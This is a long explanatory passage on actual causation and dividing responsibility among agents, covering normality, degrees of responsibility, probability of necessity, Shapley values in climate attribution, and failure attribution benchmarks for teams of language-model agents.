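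The details of the ranking matter, though. In the 2008 paper's illustration, coffee with only poison and coffee with only antidote have the same rank. The rule allows ties, so the antidote would still count as a cause, contrary to what the paper concludes. But if the rule forbade ties, no voter would have caused a candidate's 6–5 win when all voting patterns are equally normal. The solution is to rank poisoning as stranger than adding an antidote, which is sensible, but it means choosing the ranking with the verdict in mind.

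Ranking counterfactuals by normality doesn't always help. In one example, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. If both tracks are blocked, the train won't arrive whatever she does. The older definitions still count the flip as a cause of the train not arriving, because the flip would have mattered if the left-hand track had been clear. The ranking can't exclude this counterfactual, because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The 2015 definition gives the right answer without a ranking, because the left-hand track was in fact blocked.

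What counts as normal also depends on the kind of norm. If the hospital's doctors forgot most of their patients, forgetting would be statistically normal but still contrary to their duty. Two observers who agree on every event and every equation could then name different causes of the patient's illness, because one judges normality by statistics and the other by duty.

### When one agent acts on what another did

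In these stories, the agents mostly act without seeing what the others do. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue that the standard definitions fail when agents respond to what others have done.

In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold fixed that the poison is in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives. The 2015 definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, although the victim would have died with either choice. Taking normality into account makes the result worse, because a world with poison and antidote in the same drink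 is abnormal given what the assassin wants. Excluding that world leaves the death with no cause, not even the poisoning.

The but-for test also has trouble with a persistent assassin, who poisons the victim's water and would have done so later if he hadn't already. Removing the first poisoning alone doesn't save the victim, because the assassin would try again. Under this test, the cause therefore has to be a pair of actions, poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second time.

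Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two principles to exclude such results. First, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent, when choosing it, would have had the same information in the imagined world as in the actual one. Second, the cause and the circumstances imagined around it must, taken together, contain nothing superfluous. Under their definition, only the assassin caused the death in the wine example, and only the first poisoning caused it in the other.

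The result is less comfortable in the cart example if the glass is back at the third mark and Bob watches Ann and makes up whatever she leaves out. She pushes 2, he pushes 1, and the glass breaks. Under the 2015 definition, both pushes are causes, Ann's because the glass would have survived if she had stood idle while Bob still pushed 1. Under the new definition, only Bob's push is a cause, because he could have saved the glass by standing idle, while Ann could not have saved it alone, since Bob would have made up for her missing push. Anyone who thinks Ann helped to break the glass by doing two thirds of the pushing will want to keep the older definition.

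### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern suggested in 2004 that causal responsibility should come in degrees. An agent's *degree of responsibility* is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent's act decisive. If the act was decisive already, *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

When a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Each marksman in the siege has a degree of 1/3, because the other two would have had to hold their fire before his shot became decisive. The barrister has a degree of 1, since in Lagnado and colleagues' model nobody would have fired if he had not aimed his gun. Degrees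 are not shares of a whole, so several people can be fully responsible for the same outcome.

With the glass at the first mark, Ann and Bob each have a degree of 1/2, because either push would be decisive if the other person were idle, which counts as one change. This treats a drop in Ann's force from 2 to 0 as a single change. If each unit of force counts separately, it takes two changes to make Bob decisive and one to make Ann decisive, so Bob's degree falls to 1/3 and Ann's stays at 1/2. Lagnado and colleagues point out that the choice of unit can affect the result in this way.

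Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what they believed.

When agents act repeatedly, the degree of responsibility also depends on how we count an agent's own later actions. If the persistent assassin poisons the water once, his degree is 1/2, because saving the victim requires both cancelling the poisoning and preventing the second attempt. An assassin who would have given up after one attempt has a degree of 1, so the more determined killer gets a lower degree. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own further misdeeds.

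They tested their corrections on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players starts with cards numbered from 1 to *N*. In every round a prize card is turned up, all four players play a card at once, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. They treated the members of one team as the agents and asked which of their plays had caused the team not to win, using 50 games for each *N* from 4 to 8.

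In games with six cards each, the two agents made 12 plays between them. In at least half of these games, the 2015 definition counted two or more plays as parts of causes when, by the researchers' first principle, they should only have been part of the background. The but-for test did this with three or more. When the definitions were corrected, the largest change in the agents' degrees of responsibility in any game, added over both agents, was 50 to 112 per cent, depending on how the degrees were calculated. A typical change may have been much smaller, and the changes are corrections only for someone who accepts the two principles.

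The method of calculation affected how responsibility was divided, even once the definition of a cause was settled. In one five-card game, every player always matched the prize card and the result was a 0–0 draw. Under the new definition, 19 combinations of a cause and a change would have won the game. With methods that used more of this information, most of the responsibility shifted from one agent to the other, partly because one agent had three first cards that could have led to a win and the other had two.

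### When the background is uncertain

These calculations assume that the investigator knows how the opponents would have answered a different card, but a record of the game shows only how they answered the cards actually played. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, therefore sample ten versions of the hidden background conditions that are consistent with the record, calculate the degrees of responsibility in each, and average the results.

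The calculation is hard because the number of possible combinations of changes grows very quickly. For a single ten-card game of Euchre, an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion steps. With the background known, their search method found the exact degrees of responsibility in at most 420,000 steps.

When the background was unknown, faster computation did not ensure accurate estimates. In Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, the estimates for both agents came within 0.25 of the exact degree in more than three quarters of runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.25 could make a minor contributor look like a major one. Triantafyllou and Radanovic conclude that when the record contains too little information about the background, even unlimited computing power can't recover the exact degrees. An investigator should then report the spread across the samples as well as the average, because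 an average of 0.5 could mean that the agent was half responsible in every sample, or fully responsible in half of them and not at all in the rest.

### How people assign responsibility

The formula 1/(*k* + 1) can conflict with people's own sense of responsibility. Suppose somebody is attacked and none of several bystanders helps, though any one of them could have stopped the attack. Each bystander's failure to help was decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many bystanders there were. But people tend to feel less responsible when others could also have helped than when they are the only bystander.

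Lagnado and colleagues suggest that people combine *pivotality* and *criticality* when they judge responsibility. Pivotality, which the formula measures, is how close an agent came to making a difference. Criticality is how important the agent seemed to the outcome before anyone acted. A lone bystander is more critical than one of ten, although both are equally pivotal if nobody helps.

In one study, 40 people recruited online judged players in a game show. Each player had to click on a moving dot often enough within a time limit. Some challenges required every player on the team to succeed, some required at least one success, and others mixed the two rules. Participants first rated how critical a given player was, then saw the results and rated how responsible that player was, both on scales from 0 to 100.

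When the rules of the challenge stayed the same, average responsibility rose with pivotality. It was 48 when two changes would have made the player decisive, 58 when one would have, and 82 or 90 when the player was decisive. When pivotality stayed the same, responsibility rose with criticality, from 31 to 54 in one comparison and from 25 to 66 in another. Criticality could outweigh pivotality. When all four players failed, people held a player more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed than if one success would have been enough. The formula gives the opposite order, with a degree of 1/4 when everyone was needed and 1 when one success was enough.

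Across all situations, the formula alone had a correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings, and a weighted combination of the formula and criticality reached 0.90. This is good evidence that criticality matters. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because replacing it with a yes-or-no test of whether the player was decisive gave 0.89. The teams were small and the players didn't influence one another, so the results may not apply to a company with managers and subordinates.

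We also can't use ratings like these to decide which definition of causation is correct. Even if most people blame a lone bystander more than each of ten who stood together, someone could still argue that each of the ten deserves just as much blame. Halpern doesn't claim to have the right definition, and says the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

### Causing an outcome and being able to prevent it

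Some recent work distinguishes whether an agent caused the outcome from whether the agent could have prevented it, two questions that the word "responsible" tends to merge. The answers differ for Suzy, who broke the bottle but could not have saved it, since Billy's rock was right behind hers.

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect the two questions by turning a causal model into a game in which agents move in causal order, each seeing the results of earlier moves. In their example, a car has a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. The detection system signals, the driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The signal and the braking each pass the but-for test as causes of the safe outcome. Correspondingly, the detection system in the game could have brought about a collision by not signaling, provided that the driver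 and the assistant behaved as the model predicts.

In general, if a group's acts together pass the but-for test, the group had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome, as long as everyone else followed the model. For other causes under the 2015 definition, the group may not have had such a strategy on its own. When Bob makes up whatever Ann leaves out, her push is a cause only because we hold his push fixed. She could have saved the glass only through a joint strategy with Bob. In Suzy's case, we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, so she has a strategy only in a version of the game where his rock can't hit.

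Kerkhove and colleagues also state the converse, that if a group has such a strategy, its acts are a cause. This needs an extra condition, because a group with a strategy can include any number of superfluous members, and the third clause of Halpern's definition excludes them from a cause. For example, Ann, Bob and a passer-by could together have saved the glass, but the passer-by did nothing to break it.

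The opposite mismatch, in which someone could have prevented an outcome but didn't cause it, often involves a failure to act. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance contrast a prison guard who loads the gun that another guard fires at an inmate with a doctor whose absence leads to a patient's death. They call the responsibility of the guard who loads the gun causal and the doctor's strategic, because in their account doing nothing is never an actual cause. They also define combined forms of responsibility, and show that the three notions don't always apply to the same agents.

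Karimian and colleagues disagree with Halpern about when inaction counts as a cause, not about the facts. Halpern counts the assigned doctor's failure to treat a patient as a cause of the patient's illness. For Karimian and colleagues, an inquiry could find that the absent doctor did not cause the death but was still responsible for it, because the doctor could have prevented it.

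## Dividing a joint effect into shares

Two people can each be fully responsible for breaking a glass, but together they owe the shop for only one glass. To settle who pays what, we divide the joint effect into *shares*, which add up to the whole. Disputes over shares often involve illness or weather, where nobody can observe what caused the particular case and the evidence comes from populations. The first question is how much we can learn from such evidence about one case with one suspected cause.

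### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose a large, flawless trial randomly gives half its volunteers a new drug and the other half a dummy pill. In the drug group, 80% get a headache, compared with 50% in the dummy-pill group. Nora is one of the volunteers who took the drug and got a headache. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that such a volunteer would not have had a headache without the drug. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a statistical version of the but-for test.

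As in the earlier sepsis example, the two percentages don't determine this probability. Both of these populations of 100 people would produce the trial's results:

| When the person gets a headache | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the drug | 50 | 30 |
| Only with the drug | 30 | 50 |
| Only without the drug | 0 | 20 |
| Never | 20 | 0 |

In each population, 80 people get a headache with the drug and 50 get one without it. The drug makes the difference for 30 of the 80 in the first population and for 50 of the 80 in the second, so the probability of necessity is 0.375 or 0.625. It can't be lower, because the drug adds 30 headaches overall and so must cause at least 30. It can't be higher, because only 50 people would have been free of a headache without it. If the risk is *p* with the exposure and *q* without it, the general limits are

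max(0, (*p* − *q*)/*p*) and min(1, (1 − *q*)/*p*)

A court can't determine from this trial whether the drug more probably than not caused Nora's headache, however many volunteers take part.

The usual way to get a single number is again to assume *monotonicity*, here meaning that the drug never prevents a headache. That rules out the 20 people in the third row and leaves only the first population, so the answer is 0.375. The trial can't confirm the assumption, because the drug raises the headache rate in both populations.

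A more detailed record might settle the matter. Suppose half the volunteers suffer from migraines. All of them get a headache without the drug, and 60% get one with it. The other half get a headache if and only if they take the drug. The overall rates are still 80% with the drug and 50% without it, but this is the second population. The drug certainly caused Nora's headache if she doesn't suffer from migraines, and certainly didn't if she does, because she would have had one anyway.

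Epidemiologists call (*p* − *q*)/*p* the *attributable fraction* among the exposed. It is 37.5% here, and the trial does identify it, because it describes the net fall in headaches if these people had not taken the drug. The fraction can also be calculated for a whole population. If half take the drug, 65% get headaches, and withdrawing it would reduce that to 50%, so the attributable fraction is 15/65, or 23%. Both figures are net of the headaches that the drug prevents, so they equal the proportion of headaches that it caused only if it prevents none.

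Some legal arguments overlook this difference. Under the "doubling of risk" rule, a claimant has to show that an exposure more than doubled the risk of the disease, which means an attributable fraction above one half. Nora would lose because the drug multiplied her risk by only 1.6, even though the probability that it caused her headache could still be 62.5%. Courts don't always apply the rule. Luo and colleagues cite *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a 2011 case about a fatal asbestos disease, in which the UK Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to an exposure at work that had raised the risk by only about 18%, because it had materially increased the risk.

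### When two causes are both necessary

A worker who smoked and breathed in asbestos develops lung cancer. Luo and colleagues use lung cancer rates from an earlier study: 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Under monotonicity, the probability that smoking was necessary for this worker's cancer is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51, or 85%. For asbestos it is (4.51 − 0.95)/4.51, or 79%. The two probabilities add up to 164%, so they can't be shares of responsibility.

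Among 10,000 workers with both exposures, we would expect 451 cases. The rates allow a range of explanations for them, and this table shows the two extremes:

| When the worker would have developed cancer | Cases at one extreme | Cases at the other | How to split each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 301 | 356 | half each |
| With smoking, whatever the asbestos | 83 | 28 | all to smoking |
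| With asbestos, whatever the smoking | 55 | 0 | all to asbestos |
| With either exposure | 0 | 55 | half each |
| With or without them | 12 | 12 | neither |

Adding the probabilities of necessity counts every case in the first row twice, because both exposures were necessary. It leaves out the fourth row, where neither was necessary, so with other data the total could be less than 100%.

The last column is the main rule that Luo and colleagues propose. It gives smoking 233.5 of the 451 cases at both extremes, because any change in the number of cases that needed both exposures comes with changes elsewhere that cancel it out. The rates therefore identify the shares without identifying how many workers there are of each kind:

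smoking: (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12)/(2 × 4.51) = 51.8%
asbestos: (4.51 + 0.67 − 0.95 − 0.12)/(2 × 4.51) = 45.6%

The remaining 2.7% goes to background causes. These figures depend on three causal assumptions: neither exposure ever prevents cancer, neither affects the other, and people with different exposures don't also differ in some unrecorded way that affects their risk. They also depend on the rule for splitting each case, and Luo and colleagues try three others:

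| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| More weight on the worker's own vulnerability | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| More weight on smoking | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
| More weight on the workplace | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

The data only partially identify the shares under the last two rules, but the ranges are 1.2 percentage points wide. Changing the rule can move smoking's share by almost 30 points and change which exposure gets the larger share. Better data on the workers would therefore do very little to settle a dispute between people who use different rules.

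The workplace rule also gives asbestos 20% of a case that smoking alone would have caused. Luo and colleagues suggest this rule for situations where negligent exposure seems more blameworthy than smoking. That may be a good reason to make an employer pay, but the 20% is no longer a share of causation. They leave open how a court should choose between the rules.

### Shapley's formula

The equal-split rule is a special case of a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Let *v*(*S*) be the result when only the agents in group *S* act, measured so that it is zero when nobody does. With *n* agents in total, agent *i*'s *Shapley value* is

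*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in it. The second bracket is the difference *i* makes by joining *S*. The first is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* if the agents join one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average difference an agent makes, over all the orders in which everybody could have joined.

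For example, A unlocks a warehouse, and B and C each bring a van big enough for all the stock. The theft needs A together with B or C, and all three take part. There are six possible orders. A completes the theft in the four orders where A comes second or third. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. Here is how the result compares with simpler methods:

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
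|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one agent from the full group | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Add one agent to an empty scene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

Removing one agent at a time gives the right total in the warehouse case, but only because it assigns nothing to B and C, even though the theft needed at least one of them. In other cases the total is wrong. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example with two factors where this method assigns zero to both. The method would also assign zero to both Ann and Bob when the glass stands at the first mark. Adding one agent at a time fails in the warehouse case because nobody could have carried out the theft alone.

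The Banzhaf value averages over all possible groups of other agents, weighted equally, instead of over orders. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) notes that it equals the Shapley value for two factors, but that Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total.

Four axioms single out Shapley's formula. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, lists them as follows:

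- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole effect.
- Symmetry: two agents who would make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- Null player: an agent who makes no difference to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if we add two effects together, each agent's share of the sum is the sum of their separate shares.

No other formula satisfies all four. If an effect occurs exactly when every member of some group acts, the null player axiom gives nothing to anyone outside the group, symmetry gives its members equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to the whole effect. We can build any other effect by adding and subtracting effects of this kind, and by linearity the shares add and subtract in the same way. The warehouse theft is one unit for A with B, plus one for A with C, minus one for all three together, because the first two units count the same theft twice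 when all three act. A's share is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

The axioms require the formula to split every interaction equally among the agents necessary for it, so the resulting shares don't show how much each agent contributed to that interaction.

### What counts as not acting

To calculate *v*(*S*), we have to specify what everybody outside *S* does instead. In the earlier sales example, Ivy finds customers and Leo sells to them, and together they make 12 sales a week. If Jack would otherwise do Ivy's job and Kim would do Leo's, there would be 2 sales. Replacing only Jack with Ivy adds 4, replacing only Kim with Leo adds 2, and making both changes adds 10. The Shapley values are then 6 for Ivy and 4 for Leo, and the other 2 sales would have happened anyway. If nobody would otherwise do either job, there would be no sales unless both Ivy and Leo worked, so they get 6 each. Both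 calculations satisfy the four axioms, so we can't use the axioms to choose between them.

The natural baseline may be obeying the rule for a person who broke it, and might be the level in some past year for a greenhouse gas. Jansma holds gas concentrations at their 1750 values. When agents respond to one another, we also have to decide whether the others would have adjusted if one had acted differently.

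In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) apply the Shapley value to *stochastic games*, in which agents act at the same time and chance partly determines what happens next. They calculate a group's value by assuming that its members keep the strategies they actually used and everyone else does whatever makes the bad outcome least likely.

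In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. The first car would still have slid with probability 0.2 if it had braked, and the second with probability 0.6. A crash happens only if both cars keep moving.

| Which cars keep to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

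The first car's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. These add up to 0.88, and the other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained if both had braked. The first car gets the larger share because braking would have been more likely to stop it than the second car.

That is reasonable if neither car's grip could have been different. But if the second car had no working brakes, its share would be zero and the first car's would be 0.8. Most people would want to know who decided to send the second car out in the snow. The formula can take that into account only if the model includes the decision to drive, so the shares also depend on where the model starts.

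Mu and Najib prove that their measure satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. They also state, wrongly, that an agent's responsibility can't fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, as long as the broader outcome was avoidable. Suppose Ann breaks a glass and Bob breaks a plate. By their definition, Ann's responsibility for the broken glass is 1, but her responsibility for something being broken is only 1/2, because Bob's act was enough for that too. The lower figure makes sense, but it means that someone can reduce their share by describing the damage more vaguely. Mu and Najib don't claim that their account of responsibility is definitive.

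*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on road accidents, makes the comparison in the opposite direction. It starts with the recorded crash, switches some drivers to the safest available policy, and keeps the others' recorded actions. For the two cars in the snow this again gives 0.64 and 0.24, because reversing the comparison doesn't change a Shapley value. The two approaches can disagree in longer episodes, because Niu and colleagues examine one moment at a time and assume that everybody drives as safely as possible afterwards. They therefore assign no responsibility to a reckless move at that moment if safe driving could still have prevented the crash, even if the other drivers did not drive safely.

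### Who warmed the planet

In 1997 Brazil proposed basing countries' targets for cutting emissions on how much global warming each had caused, and researchers have calculated such contributions ever since. Carbon Brief's *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?* attributes 20% of the carbon dioxide released since 1850 to the United States, 11% to China, 7% to Russia and 3% to the United Kingdom. These figures include emissions from forestry and other land use, and count emissions in the country where they occurred.

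Every part of that description involves a choice. Skeie and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective Has a Strong Effect on the Calculation of Historical Contributions*, found that such choices can change the ranking of countries. Davies (2017) reports in *Simple climate change contribution measure 'remains elusive'* that their choices included which gases to count, when to start, whether to adjust for population, and whether to assign emissions to the country that extracts a fuel, burns it or consumes the goods made with it. Carbon Brief's *Revealed* assigns emissions under colonial rule to the ruling country instead of the colony. Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, in *Comparative analysis greenhouse gas emissions developed and developing countries*, vary which countries count as developed.

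| Choice | Whose share | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which gases to count | Industrialised countries on the UN climate treaty's Annex I list | 68% (fossil carbon dioxide only) | 54% (with methane and nitrous oxide) |
| Who answers for colonial emissions | United Kingdom | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Who answers for colonial emissions | Netherlands | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Who counts as developed | Developed countries | about half | under 40% |

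None of these differences comes from uncertainty about how the climate works. The choice of formula also matters because the effects of different countries' emissions don't simply add up. The clearest example is methane, which traps less heat per extra tonne when the air already contains a lot of it, so every country's emissions slightly weaken the effect of everyone else's. We therefore get a larger estimate of the warming from a country's methane if we add its emissions to a preindustrial world than if we remove them from today's.

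*Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (Wheatley, 2025) compares the usual remove-one method with Shapley values for fourteen groups of countries, plus international shipping and aviation. The Shapley values add up to the model's total warming of 0.762 °C, while the remove-one figures add up to 0.739 °C and leave 0.023 °C unassigned. That is about as much warming as 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause, far more than most countries have ever emitted. Wheatley estimates that removing one country at a time understates the warming from methane by about 20%.

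For total warming, the choice of formula still matters less than other choices, such as the climate model and which causes of warming to include. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, found that changing the formula typically moved regions' shares by up to a few per cent, about a fifth of the range produced by those other choices. Wheatley's results fit this pattern. When he added carbon dioxide from land use, the contribution of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay rose from 0.039 °C to 0.092 °C, and the combined contribution of China, India and South Africa overtook the European Union's.

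Interactions can be much larger when the effect has a threshold. Jansma used a simple climate model to calculate how far, and for how long, a high-emission scenario would take warming above 2 °C by 2100, and got 141.3 degree-years. The effects of fourteen factors, each acting alone, add up to only 108.9. A gas that would cause 1.5 °C of warming by itself contributes nothing on this measure, but it can add a great deal once another gas has caused 2 °C of warming. The Shapley values include these interactions. They are 126.8 degree-years for carbon dioxide, 17.5 for methane and negative for some factors that cool the planet.

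That calculation took 16,384 runs of the model, one for each combination of factors. Two hundred countries would need about 10⁶⁰ runs, which is impossible. Jansma instead recommends drawing random orders of the factors and averaging the difference each factor makes across them. The estimates for individual factors contain some error, but they always add up to the correct total.

### From warming to companies and heatwaves

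Courts are more likely to deal with companies and particular disasters. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied 213 heatwaves since 2000 and the 180 largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. They attribute 0.67 °C of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023 to these producers, and half of that to only 14 of them. The producers account for 57% of all human carbon dioxide emissions, and 75% of those from fossil fuels and cement. These figures assign the emissions from burning a fuel to the company that produced it, and none to the driver or power station that burned it.

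A little warming can greatly change the probability of an extreme heatwave, by an amount that depends on how warm the world already is. Quilcaille and colleagues therefore average two estimates of each producer's effect on the probability, one from removing the producer from the actual world and one from adding it to a world without the other emitters. This average equals the Shapley value when there are two contributors, but may differ from it when there are more. In the warehouse example, it would assign A half of the theft and leave the rest unexplained. For the heatwaves, the researchers checked whether the effects added up to the total probability and excluded the one event where they didn't.

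According to the paper, even Elgaugol, the smallest of the producers, made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. This figure is easy to misread as Elgaugol's share of the increase. Suppose the chance of a heatwave has risen from one in 100 million to one in 100, and a company accounts for 1% of the rise. It has added one chance in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the original probability. A hundred companies of the same size could each have added that much, with each accounting for only 1% of the rise.

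Quilcaille and colleagues' method doesn't show that the "sole emissions" of these companies would have made the heatwaves possible, as they claim. Half of each estimate comes from removing the company's emissions from a world that everyone else has already warmed, where a little extra warming raises the odds of an extreme event most.

The climate scientist Karsten Haustein told Scientific American that the work adds to the chain of causality and that "we absolutely can allocate blame, and we absolutely should." The study gives a court much better evidence about what each company's emissions did, but blame also depends on what the companies knew and could have done, which a climate model can't determine.

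### Is there a true division?

Asking how many of the 12 sales were due to Ivy is a bit like asking how much of a field's area is due to its length. Once we know how many sales every possible pair would have made, no further experiment could show that the right division is 6 and 6 rather than 8 and 4. This is a good argument that interactions have no true division. Skeie and colleagues similarly see no single correct answer for warming, and recommend publishing a range of results based on different choices. *Calculating historical contributions to climate change* argues that even the decision to include the climate's non-linear behaviour is political.

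People who favour the Shapley value can accept all of this. Wheatley describes warming allocation as more than a problem in physical science and looks for a method that reasonable parties would agree to. If a bill has to be paid, somebody will divide it, and anyone who prefers a different division has to reject at least one of the four axioms. Others can then ask which one and why, which is better than arguing about the shares directly.

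The axioms are not equally convincing. The rule that an agent who made no difference gets nothing is hard to dispute. Symmetry depends only on effects, so C would get the same share as B even if C was an innocent driver whom A had hired under false pretences. Equal shares may be right as a measure of causation but badly wrong as the basis for a compensation order.

Efficiency assumes a fixed total to divide, as with a bill, but responsibility need not have one. Engl (2022), in *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, criticises an earlier measure whose shares always add up to 1, because it dilutes responsibility even when each person's act was essential. In Engl's account, coauthors who all had to do their part can each be fully responsible for the book. *WeightedSHAP* (2022), which explains the predictions of machine-learning models, also drops efficiency, on the grounds that axioms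 designed for economics don't carry over naturally to attribution.

Linearity makes sense for separate sums of money, but it makes the shares depend on the scale we use. Suppose one change doubles sales, another multiplies them by 100, and together they multiply them by 200. On the original sales scale, the Shapley value gives the larger change 75% of the increase. On a logarithmic scale, there is no interaction to divide, and the larger change gets 87%.

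The result also depends on who counts as a separate agent. In the warehouse theft, B and C together have a third of the responsibility. If they belong to one firm and we treat the firm as a single agent, it gets half, even though the theft is the same. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) say they picked the Shapley value over the alternatives for its "familiarity and its canonicity".

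The axioms can therefore justify a division only to parties who already agree on the baseline, the scale and the list of agents, and who accept that there is a total to divide. How much this limit matters depends on how strongly the agents' effects interact. Removing the European Union's emissions and calculating its Shapley value both give about 0.12 °C, so its share hardly depends on the method. For New Zealand, which has large methane emissions, the first method gives 0.0020 °C and the second gives 0.0023 °C, so it has more reason to dispute the choice of method.

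## Finding the responsible agent in teams of language models

A team of language-model agents can leave a much better record than the cart did. Each agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of the situation and then writes a message or uses a tool, such as a web browser. The software that runs the team can log every message and its author. When the team gets a task wrong, its developers want to know which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, and at which step, so they can fix it. Finding that agent and step is called *failure attribution*. Researchers have built several benchmarks for it since 2025, but people still disagree about the answers even when they can read the whole log.

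### The earliest decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed the definition of responsibility that most later work has followed. A mistake in a failed run is a *decisive error* if correcting it, with every earlier step unchanged, makes the run succeed. A run may contain several decisive errors, so the responsible agent is the one that made the earliest.

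Suppose a team has to find the year a museum opened. At step 2 a searcher reports 1931 instead of 1913. At step 5 a checker, whose job is to compare the report with its source, approves it, and the team submits the wrong year. Correcting either error would have saved the run, so both are decisive. The searcher is responsible only because, by convention, we choose the earliest decisive error. No fact about the run requires this convention, and choosing the latest decisive error would give an equally definite answer, the checker.

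In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and misses it, they attribute the failure to that agent, because the team could still have recovered until then. Their rule makes the checker responsible in this log, so a model that blamed the searcher would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

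The definition also depends on what happens after the corrected step. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any log decisive, even a harmless one, because a run with no later mistakes will succeed. Their annotators seem to have looked instead for mistakes serious enough to lead to the failure. But if we keep the later steps exactly as recorded, a log with two separate fatal mistakes has no decisive error, just as neither push passes the but-for test when the glass stands at the first mark.

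### How well models read the logs

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failure logs from 127 teams that used tools to answer questions. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels and settled those by discussion.

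Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent and was right 53.5% of the time on average. The best method for finding the step, showing the model one step at a time until it reported a mistake, was right only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, several methods did worse than random guessing.

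Scores have risen a lot since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives results for Opus-5, a recent Anthropic model, which we can set beside the original ones for GPT-4o. In every row of this table, the model had to work without knowing the right answer to the team's question:

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
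|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| One step at a time, Opus-5 | 54% | 42% | 59% | 26% |
| Influence graphs, Opus-5 | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |

Most of the improvement in finding steps comes from replacing the model, since the second and third rows use the same method. Even the best method in the table misses the labelled step in about 7 out of 10 long logs. A later paper, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, but finds that steps are still much harder to identify than agents.

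When Zhang and colleagues added up the early methods' verdicts across all the Magentic-One logs, every method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, the one that operated the web browser. These verdicts may therefore help a developer decide which agent to improve, even though they are often wrong about individual runs.

### How far experts agree

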